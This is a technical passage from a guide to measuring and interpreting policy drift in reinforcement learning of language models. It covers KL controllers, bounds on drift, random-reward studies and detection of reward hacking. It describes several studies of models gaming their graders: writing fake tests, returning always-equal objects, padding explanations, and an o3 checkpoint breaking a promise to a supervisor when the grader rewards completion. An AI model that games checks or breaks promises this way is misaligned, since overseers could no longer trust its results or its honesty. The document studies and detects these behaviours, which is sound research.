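Raising the penalty coefficient, β, is a gentler response that suits a run that is drifting too fast but still improving. It is less suitable once the run has passed its peak, because in Gao's experiments a penalty improved the gold score no more than stopping early did, and stopping requires no further training. The penalty must also have the right gradient. With k3 in the loss, for example, it may barely discourage a new way of exploiting the reward.

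A higher β also does not reliably prevent forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, RL with β = 0.05 and RL with no penalty gave a similar balance of learning and forgetting, except when Llama models trained on instruction following. In Padmanabhan and colleagues' supervised experiments, a penalty with β = 0.1 helped in some settings, but after training on the news articles, Llama's instruction following fell further with the penalty (to 64.9 per cent) than without it (to 68.1 per cent).

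#### Adjusting the penalty automatically

Ziegler and colleagues built an early automatic controller, which adjusts β step by step to bring KL to a chosen target:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1e)

Suppose the target is 10 nats. At a KL of 10.5 nats, e is 0.05 and β rises by 0.5 per cent. At 12 nats, e reaches its limit of 0.2 and β rises by 2 per cent, and the rise is the same at 30 nats. When KL is below the target, β falls in the same way. The researchers used targets of 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment.

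The limit on e prevents one noisy measurement from changing β sharply, but it makes the controller slow. At 2 per cent per update, β takes 35 updates to double and about 116 to grow tenfold. If the policy drifts quickly, KL can rise far above the target in that time. β then keeps rising until KL falls back below the target, and by then β may be much too high.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a similar failure with PPO. The adaptive KL penalty coefficient, β, started at 0.05, and the reward began to drop partway through training because the policy had moved so far from the original model that the penalty outweighed the reward. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher reward but a much higher KL. A controller therefore works better if it starts with a reasonable β, and after a large overshoot, rolling back is better than waiting for the penalty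 to reduce the drift.

A working controller keeps KL near the target whether or not the policy has found a way to exploit the reward, so an alarm on KL alone may never go off. The team should therefore log β as well. If β has to keep rising to hold KL steady, training is pushing the policy away from the reference model more and more strongly, and the team should read the samples again.

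## Inferring drift from reward curves and saved outputs

Many runs end without a KL curve. The software may have logged only the average reward at each step, and the team may have kept a few thousand rollouts but deleted the intermediate checkpoints. Analysts can still bound how far the policy moved, though how tightly depends on what the team saved.

### The least drift behind a rise in reward

Suppose the reference model passes a grader's check on 30 per cent of its responses to a fixed set of prompts, and the trained policy passes on 80 per cent. Write p for the first pass rate and q for the second. For a single prompt, sorting all possible responses into passes and failures splits the KL exactly into three parts:

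KL(π‖π_ref) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] + q × (KL among passing responses) + (1 − q) × (KL among failing responses)

The last two terms can't be negative, so the first two, which are the formula used earlier for the frequency of an exploit, give the least possible drift:

0.8 log(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.7) = 0.53 nats per response

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, by which replacing responses with a coarser label, such as pass or fail, can't increase the KL between two distributions. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same minimum in this way.

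The bound requires the same prompts, grader and sampling settings before and after training. The grader doesn't have to be accurate, because the argument works for any property of a response. A falling pass rate also implies drift, and a drop from 0.8 to 0.3 implies at least 0.58 nats of it.

Averaging pass rates over prompts keeps the bound valid but usually weakens it. Suppose the pass rate rises from 0.1 to 1 on half the prompts and from 0.5 to 0.6 on the rest. The averages are again 0.3 and 0.8, but the bounds for the two halves are 2.30 and 0.02 nats, which average 1.16 nats. A team that logs the pass rate for each prompt can therefore usually get a tighter bound than one that logs only the mean.

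Sampling error also weakens the bound. With one response to each of 500 prompts, the pass rates are uncertain by about 0.04. Using 0.34 and 0.765 instead of 0.3 and 0.8 gives a safer lower bound of 0.38 nats.

If the grader gives partial credit between 0 and 1, the same formula holds with average scores in place of pass rates. For rewards without a fixed range, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves a bound that applies when extreme rewards are no more common under the reference model than in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The gain in reward is then at most σ√(2KL), so the KL is at least gain²/(2σ²). A gain of 2σ therefore requires a KL of at least 2 nats.

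### What the reward leaves open

Reward alone sets no upper limit on drift. In the example, suppose every passing response now opens with a phrase that the reference model used in one in a million of its passing responses. This adds at least 0.8 × 13.8 nats, for a total of at least 11.6, but a grader that checks only the final answer gives the same reward. *Mining or Synthesis?* reports a similar difference between real runs. A method that drew 16 samples per problem had a measured KL of 0.0071, while the paper's own method had a KL of 0.0029 and was at least as accurate.

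If training with a KL penalty improved the whole penalised objective, the gain in reward must exceed β times the KL, so the KL is at most gain/β. For example, a gain of 0.5 with β = 0.05 would mean no more than 10 nats. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves a sharper result for a policy at the exact optimum, where the gain equals β times the sum of the KLs in both directions. In the earlier two-token example with β = 1, the average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.731, and the gain of 0.231 is the sum of 0.111 and 0.120 nats. But runs often stop short of the optimum, and it is hard to confirm that the penalised objective improved at all without measuring the KL, so the limit is best used as a plausibility check.

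Reward also doesn't show what changed. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward hacking that an evaluator gives many different behaviours the same score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same reward.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained 4-billion-parameter models to explain access-control decisions, such as whether an agent may use a tool, by citing the facts behind each decision. The rules cover 124,416 possible situations, few enough for a program to work out the true reasons exactly. When two explanations differed in quality, a reward that checked only the decision ranked the worse one higher 50.4 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

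During training, that reward reached its maximum almost immediately and stayed there, and 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal. The quality of the explanations barely changed, so in that run the flat curve did coincide with little change in this aspect of the policy.

A flat curve doesn't establish this, however. As an earlier section showed, sampler mismatch can move a policy among responses that earn equal rewards. Some models also change when trained on random rewards, as the next section discusses. Opposite changes can also cancel in the average. If the pass rate rises from 0.2 to 0.8 on half the prompts and falls from 0.8 to 0.2 on the other half, the average stays at 0.5 although the policy has drifted by at least 0.83 nats per response.

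### Other causes of a moving reward curve

The reward can also change while the policy stays the same, which makes the lower bound wrong. The most common cause is a change in the mix of prompts. Suppose an unchanged policy solves 90 per cent of easy problems and 30 per cent of hard ones. If the share of easy problems in a batch goes from 20 to 80 per cent, the average reward rises from 0.42 to 0.78. The formula would then give 0.27 nats of drift, although the policy has not changed. A curriculum that moves from easy to hard problems pushes the average reward down, which can hide real learning.

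Filtering prompts also distorts the average reward. Suppose a policy solves half the prompts every time and the other half 50% of the time. Its true average is 0.75, but if the software discards prompts whose sampled responses all received the same reward before logging, the curve shows about 0.5.

Changes in answer parsing or length limits can be just as misleading. Verma describes a model trained on school mathematics that looked broken when the evaluation cut responses off at 512 tokens and used a loose rule to find the answer. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, strict answer extraction and the model's thinking mode turned off, it scored 90.5 per cent, one point above the untrained model. Raising a search agent's limit to four turns per question improved accuracy by about 15 points on questions that need several searches. Verma attributes the gain to the agent no longer being stopped before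 it could finish. A new version of a judge model or a repaired unit test can also shift scores from one step to the next.

Some movement in a reward curve is noise. A batch of 16 prompts with 16 responses each contains 256 rewards, but responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If pass rates vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.35, the batch average has a standard error of about 0.09, so swings of 0.18 are not unusual. Results also vary between whole runs. Verma calculates that if the standard deviation between random seeds is 5 percentage points, detecting a 5-point difference between two recipes takes about 16 runs of each, and detecting a 2-point difference takes 99.

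The logged reward may include the KL penalty. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists two metrics for its PPO trainer. `objective/scores` is the score from the reward model, and `objective/rlhf_reward` is that score minus the penalty. The penalised reward can stay flat or fall while the score rises. If both curves were saved and the penalty coefficient β is known, the KL is the difference between them divided by β. For example, if the score is 2.5, the penalised reward is 1.5 and β is 0.05, the KL is (2.5 − 1.5)/0.05, or 20 nats per response.

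Saved responses help rule out several of these causes. One can take prompts that appear both early and late in the run and score both sets of responses with the same grader version. Any remaining difference can't come from changes in the grader, the parser or the mix of prompts. The configuration files should show whether length limits or sampling settings changed.

### Recovering drift from saved material

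If the team kept a checkpoint and the original weights, the monitoring job described earlier can still measure the KL in full. The next best source is rollouts saved with each token's log-probability. Scoring the same tokens with the reference model and subtracting its log-probabilities from the saved ones gives the k1 estimate, apart from any error from sampler mismatch.

Often a run has saved only its responses. The reference model can still score them, which gives the reference surprisal. KL equals this surprisal minus the policy's entropy. Since entropy can't be negative, the surprisal is an upper bound on the KL. If responses average 500 tokens and the surprisal is 0.30 nats per token, the KL is at most 150 nats per response.

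This bound is very loose. An unchanged model with an entropy of 0.25 nats per token would have an upper bound of 125 nats and a true KL of zero. Logged entropy makes the result far more useful. If the dashboard recorded 0.25 nats per token for the same step, the estimate is

500 × (0.30 − 0.25) = 25 nats per response

The estimate is sensitive to small errors because it is a small difference between two larger numbers. An error of 0.01 nats per token in the entropy changes the estimate by 5 nats, a fifth of the total. The entropy and the responses should therefore come from the same step, prompts and temperature, and both averages should weight tokens the same way. TRL's PPO trainer logs entropy as a sum over each response, so that figure doesn't need to be multiplied by length.

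Even without an entropy curve, knowing that entropy has fallen can give a lower bound on the KL. At step 0, the policy's entropy equals the surprisal of its outputs under the reference model. If both were 0.28 nats per token then and entropy has fallen since, a surprisal of 0.30 now implies a KL of at least 0.02 nats per token, or 10 nats over 500 tokens.

These calculations assume that the saved responses are a random sample from the policy at temperature 1. If only the highest-scoring responses were saved, the results apply only to those responses. Sampling at a low temperature can make the upper bound false. In the earlier example, with a reference model of (0.9, 0.1) and a policy of (0.6, 0.4), always choosing the most probable token gives a surprisal of 0.105 nats under the reference model, while the true KL is 0.311 nats. Saving token sequences is safer than saving plain text, because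 converting text back into tokens may produce a different sequence from the one the policy generated.

Without the reference model's weights, responses saved from step 0 can serve as its samples. Any countable property of the responses gives a lower bound on the KL by the same formula as the pass rate. For example, if the share of responses that contain a table rises from 1 to 50 per cent, the KL is at least 1.61 nats. A classifier can also give a bound, without anyone specifying the property in advance. If it is trained to separate early from late responses and then labels 90 per cent of unseen late responses and 10 per cent of unseen early ones as late, the KL is at least 1.76 nats.

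### An experiment with two judges

Saved responses can also help show when a model's behaviour changed. Testing this requires a run in which the time of the change is known. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built such a setting, called CHERRL, in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In CHERRL's tasks, a language model judges each response against written criteria, and the researchers plant one known flaw in the reward.

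Two judges, both based on Qwen3.5-27B, read every response. One scores it against the criteria, which gives the clean reward. The other checks for a single feature and returns 1 or 0. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trains on the combination:

proxy reward = clean reward + 0.5 × feature

The four features were particular words or phrases (lexical), a warm or polite closing (tone), praise of the response itself (self-praise) and a fixed structure (format). The researchers tried each feature on two datasets, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench (health questions), for a total of eight runs.

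In six runs, the policy learned to exploit the feature. The proxy reward kept rising while the clean reward levelled off or fell. The researchers dated the onset of exploitation to the first step at which two measures were both above their thresholds. One was the gap between the rewards, and the other was how common the feature was among the responses with the highest proxy scores. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common onset step. The table gives the range in brackets.

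| Dataset and feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Agent's estimate (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 75 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 86 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 132 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 383 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 454 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 482 |

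The odds ratio, calculated over the first 60 steps, is the odds of finding the feature in a good response divided by the odds of finding it in a poor one. Features that tended to accompany good responses generally spread sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that training for quality reinforced these features along with everything else in the good responses. Six runs are too few to establish the pattern firmly.

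Because of how the proxy is built, the gap between the two rewards is always half the share of responses with the feature, so a gap of 0.10 means that one response in five has it. The onset therefore shows that the feature has spread, but doesn't by itself show a loss of quality. Benchmarks provide the evidence of harm. On HealthBench, a model trained without the planted flaw scored 47.4, while the three that exploited a flaw scored between 36.1 and 44.4. Two of those three still did slightly better than the untrained model, which scored 42.8.

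In the other two runs, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, the rewards stayed close together and no exploit emerged. The researchers think these features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to discover them in time. A flaw in a reward therefore does not prove that the policy exploited it in a particular run.

#### Finding the onset from logs

The researchers then built an agent to estimate the onset from training logs. It had the prompts, responses, criteria and proxy scores at each step, but not the clean reward. It could read samples and run statistical checks. In successful cases, it compared early and late responses, formed a hypothesis about the shortcut, and searched for the period when the shortcut spread.

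The table shows the estimates from the better of two versions. Four fall within the reference range, and the other two are five and six steps too early, for a total error of 11 steps outside the ranges. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, had total errors of 80 to 329 steps when run on four models. A simpler monitor, which judged three responses at each of 16 steps without comparing steps, found no exploit in three of the six runs, and giving it the proxy scores didn't help.

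Looking only at the start and end of a run can give a badly wrong date for an exploit. In a trial during development, an agent based on another model mainly compared the first and last checkpoints. It recognised the lexical exploit on VerInstruct but dated it to step 631 instead of step 116.

The published results cover only runs with an exploit, so they don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had a single planted shortcut that left visible traces in the text. The agent was better at identifying when a change happened than what the change was. It labeled the lexical exploit on HealthBench "length inflation", even though its evidence included the planted phrase "feel free".

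### Why the starting model does not fix the date

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tested whether the onset can be estimated from how often the starting model already uses an exploit. It defined the onset as the first step at which at least half the responses contained an exploit. The test used 325 runs on programming problems. In most runs, the prompt mentioned a function called `run_tests()` that would check the solution, and the model could write that function itself. A response earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and 3 more if it passed either the real tests or the model's own. A policy could therefore replace honest solutions with fake tests without losing reward.

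A higher initial rate of exploitation did not always lead to an earlier onset. The initial rate sets the minimum drift needed for onset, but not how many steps it takes to drift that far. With the same starting model, onset depended on the order of the prompts, the number of responses per prompt and the learning rate, and it varied between repeated runs of the same recipe. Onset came earlier when training started with easy problems than with many other orders. The researchers suggest this is because the hard problems then come late in training, and their correct solutions are too rare to compete much with exploits.

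They also built a simulator that tracks the probability of correct, exploitative and other responses to each prompt. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the median onset for eight recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model. The average error was 11.3 per cent, compared with 23.5 per cent for estimates from five real runs of each recipe. Both methods had zero error on one recipe, probably because no run reached the onset before training ended. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9 and 26.9 per cent.

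The simulator requires past runs in which each response is labeled for exploitation, so it can't reconstruct a run from its reward curve. The variation between recipes is also a reason not to use another project's onset date, even if that project began with the same model.

### Adding an independent score

CHERRL's planted flaws came with a clean reward for comparison. Ordinary projects have to supply a second score that doesn't share the flaws of the first. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) plots progress on the training reward against progress on a held-out reward, after rescaling both to remove differences in starting point and scale. A healthy run stays near the diagonal, while a run whose training reward improves faster than its held-out reward falls below it. But a point below the diagonal can also mean that the model memorised its training problems. And if the same faulty grader scores the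 held-out prompts, an exploit that works on both sets will leave the run on the diagonal. Testing whether an improvement is real, and not just whether it carries over to new prompts, therefore requires a different grader.

Arunkumar and colleagues had an unusually good second way to score explanations, since their program could compute the exact reasons for every decision. In one experiment, they rewarded explanations for citing enough facts to determine the decision, with no deduction for irrelevant ones. The training reward ended at 0.940, while the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts where three determined the decision. Response length stayed ordinary, so plotting it would not have exposed the padding. The flawed reward produced worse results than training on the exact score in all ten repeat runs, and by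 more than two standard errors in seven, but the size of the difference varied.

Reading responses can also fail to expose an exploit. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) describes models that take a shortcut to the answer while writing reasoning that looks plausible. On two reasoning tasks, training accuracy rose sharply while test accuracy stagnated or fluctuated. A logged KL curve wouldn't have been enough to identify the exploit either, because KL doesn't show when quality starts to fall. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) also makes this point about KL.

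The training reward for Verma's search agent added points for a correct answer and for using retrieved text, and subtracted points for excessive, repeated or invalid searches. The agent could therefore earn points for good search behaviour even when its answer was wrong. By step 1,000 the training score had reached about 0.50, but exact-match accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8 per cent at step 500 to 19.9 per cent. Verma summarises the run as one in which reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. This simplifies the step-by-step record, in which the agent had real success at step 500 and the run had collapsed into overlong, truncated responses by step 1,302. Doubling the length limit did not prevent another collapse at step 1,416.

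The fall of seven points needs some caution. Two evaluations of another of Verma's search agents, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8 and 23.1 per cent for the same checkpoint. The fall is therefore convincing only if the same evaluation produced both figures. If it did, the conclusions about this run depend on the available evidence as follows:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
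|---|---|---|
| Training score alone | The policy changed, if the prompts and scoring stayed the same | Whether the answers improved, and how far the policy drifted |
| Score and saved responses | The agent searched about once per question and drew on the retrieved text; scoring with the reference model gives an upper bound on KL | Whether the answers were right, until someone grades them |
| Score, saved responses and held-out accuracy | The reward rose while the agent got worse at answering questions | Which part of the training caused the decline |

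## What indirect evidence can show about the cause of a change

A report on Verma's search agent might state that drift made the agent worse at answering questions. This statement combines four claims, each needing more evidence than the one before.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The policy changed | Different outputs on the same prompts, beyond sampling error, with the same grader and settings | A reward curve whose prompts or grader also changed |
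| It changed by a given amount | Log-probabilities from both models on the policy's own samples | The reward, the number of steps, or β |
| The change produced the behaviour | An intervention that alters the change and leaves other things alone | KL and the test score moving at the same time |
| It did so by a named mechanism | A test for which rival mechanisms predict different results | A story that fits the curves |

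Direct measurements of KL and entropy can show how much a policy changed, but not what effect the change had. Suppose KL rises from 5 to 40 nats over 500 steps while a test score falls. Over the same steps, responses may have grown longer, and the policy may have learned an exploit. Any of these changes could explain the lower score.

Separating these causes requires an intervention, and earlier sections described several. *Sparse but Critical* swapped a few tokens and measured the change in accuracy, Shenfeld and colleagues varied the drift by choosing different labels for the same task, and CHERRL planted a known flaw in the reward.

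An intervention can work without revealing why. If adding a KL penalty prevents a score from falling, the penalty may have preserved an existing skill, kept the policy from learning an exploit, or slowed training so much that the run ended before the score would have started to fall.

### Why do random rewards sometimes work?

The longest-running dispute of this kind concerns a result in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and assigned the rewards at random. Accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers earned the reward. Someone who saw only the accuracy curve would probably have concluded that the reward was teaching the model mathematics. Taking the two gains at face value, only 7.7 of the 29.1 points depended on rewarding correct answers.

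Random rewards don't push the policy in any particular direction on average. Suppose the software samples two different responses to a prompt and flips a coin to decide whether to reward each one. If only the first is rewarded, the update favours it. The opposite result is equally likely and produces the opposite update. If both or neither are rewarded, there is no update. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the average gradient is also zero for larger groups, before clipping and the optimiser alter it.

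Individual updates still move the policy, so it drifts from the reference model. It moves less when its samples are alike, because updates to identical responses cancel out, so a policy that happens to become nearly deterministic tends to stay that way. Some drift and some loss of entropy are therefore unsurprising, but this does not explain why accuracy should rise.

#### Five explanations

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the change to clipping. The upper clipping limit holds back unlikely tokens and barely affects likely ones (see the section on entropy), so it could strengthen habits the model already had. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, identifies the relevant habit in Qwen2.5-Math as reasoning in the style of computer code.

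Chen, Li and colleagues dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derive a limit on the size of the clipping effect under random rewards and conclude that the effect is too small to act as a learning signal. Mao and colleagues provide more direct evidence that clipping is not a necessary cause. In one set of 55 runs, no token's probability ratio left the range from 0.8 to 1.2, so clipping never took effect. Even so, 5 of the 30 runs that used only random rewards gained more than 10 points. Clipping may still make such gains larger or more common.

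A simpler explanation is that the model had already seen the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that Qwen2.5-Math-7B saw the MATH-500 problems during pretraining, and that further training made it better at recalling them. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem, Qwen could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards steadily improved its performance, random rewards gave unstable results, and inverted rewards quickly caused a collapse.

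*Checking the Checkers* adds that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a more recent competition. This is strong evidence that memorization accounts for much of the original result. Memorization can't account for every gain, because Chen and colleagues found similar gains in the Llama and QwQ families, and Mao and colleagues found some on synthetic problems.

Another explanation is that the model benefits from becoming more certain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* cites two groups, led by Shivam Agarwal and Zitian Gao, that trained models to minimise entropy without checking any answers and reported substantial improvements. Clipping under random rewards also lowers entropy. The formula from Cui and colleagues predicts no change in this case, because random advantages are unrelated to probability, but it leaves out clipping and second-order effects. However, Chen and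 colleagues found that lowering entropy was not enough by itself to improve performance, and that performance could improve while entropy rose.

They propose instead that random rewards do less damage to accurate models. Suppose the software samples eight responses and flips a coin to decide whether to reward each one. On average, it rewards one wrong response if six of the eight are correct, and three if only two are correct. Random rewards therefore reinforce fewer errors in a model that is already accurate.

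The most recent explanation, from Mao and colleagues, is that the starting model has abilities it rarely uses. If the prompt brings out useful behaviour, random updates will sometimes strengthen it. They cite two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, which both scored 3.5 per cent on synthetic arithmetic. After training with rewards for correct answers, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5 per cent and the best run from the other 55 per cent. Accuracy before training is evidently an incomplete measure of what a model is ready to learn.

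#### Identical responses, different models

If the damage from random rewards depends only on how many wrong responses earn a reward, the damage should be equal in two models trained on the same responses and rewards. Mao and colleagues tested this with two other OLMo-2 checkpoints. One was from the end of pretraining and the other from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, a stage that uses a more selective mix of text, including arithmetic problems.

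Each checkpoint generated four responses to each of 500 synthetic arithmetic problems, and coin flips set the rewards. The researchers then trained both checkpoints on both sets of responses, and repeated the procedure 16 times with new responses and rewards. They used no clipping, KL penalty or entropy bonus.

| Wrote the responses | Trained on them | Accuracy before (%) | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy (%) |
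|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint gained more on average from either set of responses, which the number of wrongly rewarded responses can't explain. But the statistical support is thin, because only one of the six planned tests held after the researchers corrected for multiple testing. That test found that, with the earlier checkpoint's responses, the later checkpoint's accuracy changed more, counting rises and falls alike. The tests of whether its accuracy improved more were inconclusive.

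The scoring rule is a bigger problem. The earlier checkpoint often answered the question and then invented another one, and the main rule could score a number from the invented part. When the researchers ignored everything after the next "Question:", the earlier checkpoint started at 41.5 per cent and the later one at 14.5 per cent, the reverse of their order under the main rule. Training lowered the earlier checkpoint's average to between 21 and 29 per cent and raised the later one's to between 38 and 39 per cent, slightly below where the earlier one had started. The later checkpoint may therefore have recovered an ability that the model had already shown before mid-training, rather than gained a new one.

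#### Prompts made of random tokens

The other experiment removed the mathematics from the training prompts. Mao and colleagues used a checkpoint from 50 billion tokens into mid-training, which scored 20.5 per cent on the arithmetic test. In one condition, they replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve the problem, show the reasoning and give a final number. In the other, they replaced the whole prompt with random tokens. Rewards were assigned by coin flip in both conditions, and the test still used real problems.

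| Result after 500 steps | Random tokens with instruction | Random tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy | 68.5% | 23.0% |
| Average accuracy | 17.5% | 20.4% |
| Runs that gained more than 10 points | 4 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Runs that changed by more than 10 points, up or down | 16 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Runs that ended at 5% or below | 8 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

The run that reached 68.5 per cent is remarkable because the model improved at arithmetic without training on any arithmetic problems or learning which answers were right. Still, it was the best of 32 runs. Average accuracy fell, and twice as many runs collapsed as made a large gain. The experiment firmly establishes that accuracy rose and fell much more with the instruction than without it. It doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction, since the fully random prompts also left out digits and words such as "solve" and "answer".

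The weights changed by similar amounts in both conditions. At the end of training, the norm of the LoRA matrix that starts at zero averaged 2.10 with the instruction and 2.30 without it. A team that tracked only weight distance would have missed that half the runs in one condition had changed sharply at arithmetic, while none in the other had.

#### How much is answer format?

Chen and colleagues also cite Oertell and colleagues, who attribute gains from random rewards partly to how researchers evaluate the models. Mao and colleagues' results give this some support. In their main series of OLMo-2 runs, 15 runs with random rewards finished at or above 50 per cent under a lenient rule that accepts an answer in several forms. Under a strict rule that requires a separate answer line, all 15 scored below 50 per cent, and most scored zero.

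Evaluation code can differ in less obvious ways. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), which studies how much answer format contributes to RL's gains outside the training domain, describes a step in the code for evaluating Qwen2.5-Math. If the correct answer is a letter from A to E and the usual extraction doesn't find one, the code looks for a letter elsewhere in the text. An evaluator without that step could mark the same response wrong. Checking for this by rescoring saved responses under two or more rules takes little compute.

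*Checking the Checkers* calls the question of random rewards open, because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. More than one explanation could also be correct. A memorised answer is an ability that a model may have but rarely use, so contamination and latent ability could both contribute to the gains in Qwen2.5-Math. Clipping is the least likely to be a necessary cause, because there were also gains in runs where it never took effect.

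A team can test whether its reward caused a gain by repeating the run with coin-flip rewards. It will need several repeats because results can vary widely: eight random-reward runs from one OLMo-2 checkpoint ended anywhere between 2.5 and 77.5 per cent. If only one random-reward run in eight makes a large gain, there is a 51 per cent chance that none of five control runs will make one.

### Intervening inside the model

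Changing the rewards or prompts shows what a training outcome depends on, but not what happens inside the trained model. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for a mechanism in the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems, using an incomplete set of tests as the proxy reward. The model could cheat these tests in three ways, one of which was to return an object that counts as equal to any value. A complete set of tests supplied the gold score. The proxy pass rate rose to 0.86, while the gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. These curves show that the policy was exploiting the tests, but not how it came to do so.

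The researchers suspected that the model first learns how its grader works. They called this ability PRIME, after the paper's title, and divided it into judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the tests will accept it, and explaining how to exploit any difference between the two. To measure it, they asked every checkpoint about the same solutions, and two other language models scored the replies.

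The three parts of the ability crossed the researchers' threshold at about steps 27, 47 and 103, and sustained cheating began at about step 164. Among checkpoints that cheated on fewer than 5 per cent of problems, those with high PRIME scores were followed 20 steps later by cheating on 37 per cent of problems, compared with 5 per cent for those with low scores.

That makes PRIME a useful warning, but a forecast can work without identifying a cause. To test for a cause, the researchers intervened on the model. For each part of the ability, they compared the model's average activations when it showed that part strongly and when it showed it weakly, and treated the difference as a direction. They then ablated all three directions, meaning they removed them from the activations as the model ran.

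Cheating fell by 26 percentage points, a larger drop than from removing random directions or directions computed from shuffled labels. Coding accuracy without a grader fell only from 0.61 to 0.59, whereas removing a direction associated with coding success lowered it to 0.44. The drop in cheating was therefore not just the result of general damage to the model.

This is much better evidence for a mechanism than any curve could provide, but the ablation also made ordinary failures more common and made solutions that passed the proxy tests and met part of the gold standard less common. Beigi and colleagues therefore don't treat the ablation as a clean fix, and they don't argue that PRIME is the only mechanism behind the cheating. Their experiments cover only programming, with exploits the researchers already knew about.

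They also switched a copy of the model to the gold reward at about step 180 to test what happens when the reward improves. Cheating fell from 40 to 6 per cent within 20 steps, and later to 3 per cent, but the PRIME score stayed at about 0.73. When they brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps, sustained cheating returned in only 22 steps. A team that checked the outputs just before this second switch would have wrongly concluded that the problem was gone.

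### Two policies with the same outputs

Some differences between policies don't appear in their training outputs. Suppose one policy does what users want, and another does whatever it predicts the grader will reward. When the grader rewards what users want, both policies can produce the same responses with the same probabilities. They then earn the same reward, and the KL between them on those prompts is zero.

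In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separate the two by changing what a model believes. They fine-tune two copies of the model, each on a different set of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In the first set, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python), while users prefer ordinary loops. The second set reverses these preferences. If the first copy then writes more comprehensions than the second, the model is following the grader.

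The documents need to describe both the grader and the users. If they covered only the grader, a model that follows its users' preferences might infer that users share the grader's taste and switch to comprehensions. In preliminary tests with documents about only one of them, the researchers couldn't tell whether a model had learned to follow the grader's preferences or the users'.

They applied the full method to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete the coding assignment only by breaking that promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. The other set swapped what the grader rewards and what the leaders want.

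| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards completion | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The copies of each checkpoint differed only in the documents, so this is good evidence that beliefs about the grader affected the model's honesty. It is weaker evidence that RL strengthened the effect, because all the checkpoints come from one run. Later checkpoints might just absorb new documents better. If so, the model should also have become more sensitive to conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and the company's leadership, but in tests of coding style that sensitivity changed comparatively little.

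Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with known aims. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified whom each of three models had learned to please, but on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They also tested two models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat on unit tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points in the model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original, and 15 points in the one based on Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 in the original.

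A negative result from this method would be hard to interpret, because the researchers had to adjust the documents and training extensively before it worked, and models don't always recall the documents during a task. Fine-tuning might also change more than the intended belief. Højmark and colleagues did not broadly compare the original and fine-tuned models on unrelated prompts. One way to do so would be to measure the KL between them on ordinary requests. Most of the tasks were short, unlike the long projects where hidden aims would matter most.

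### Reading common patterns

Most teams won't run experiments like these every time a curve moves. It takes less work to list the plausible causes of a pattern and choose a measurement that distinguishes between them.

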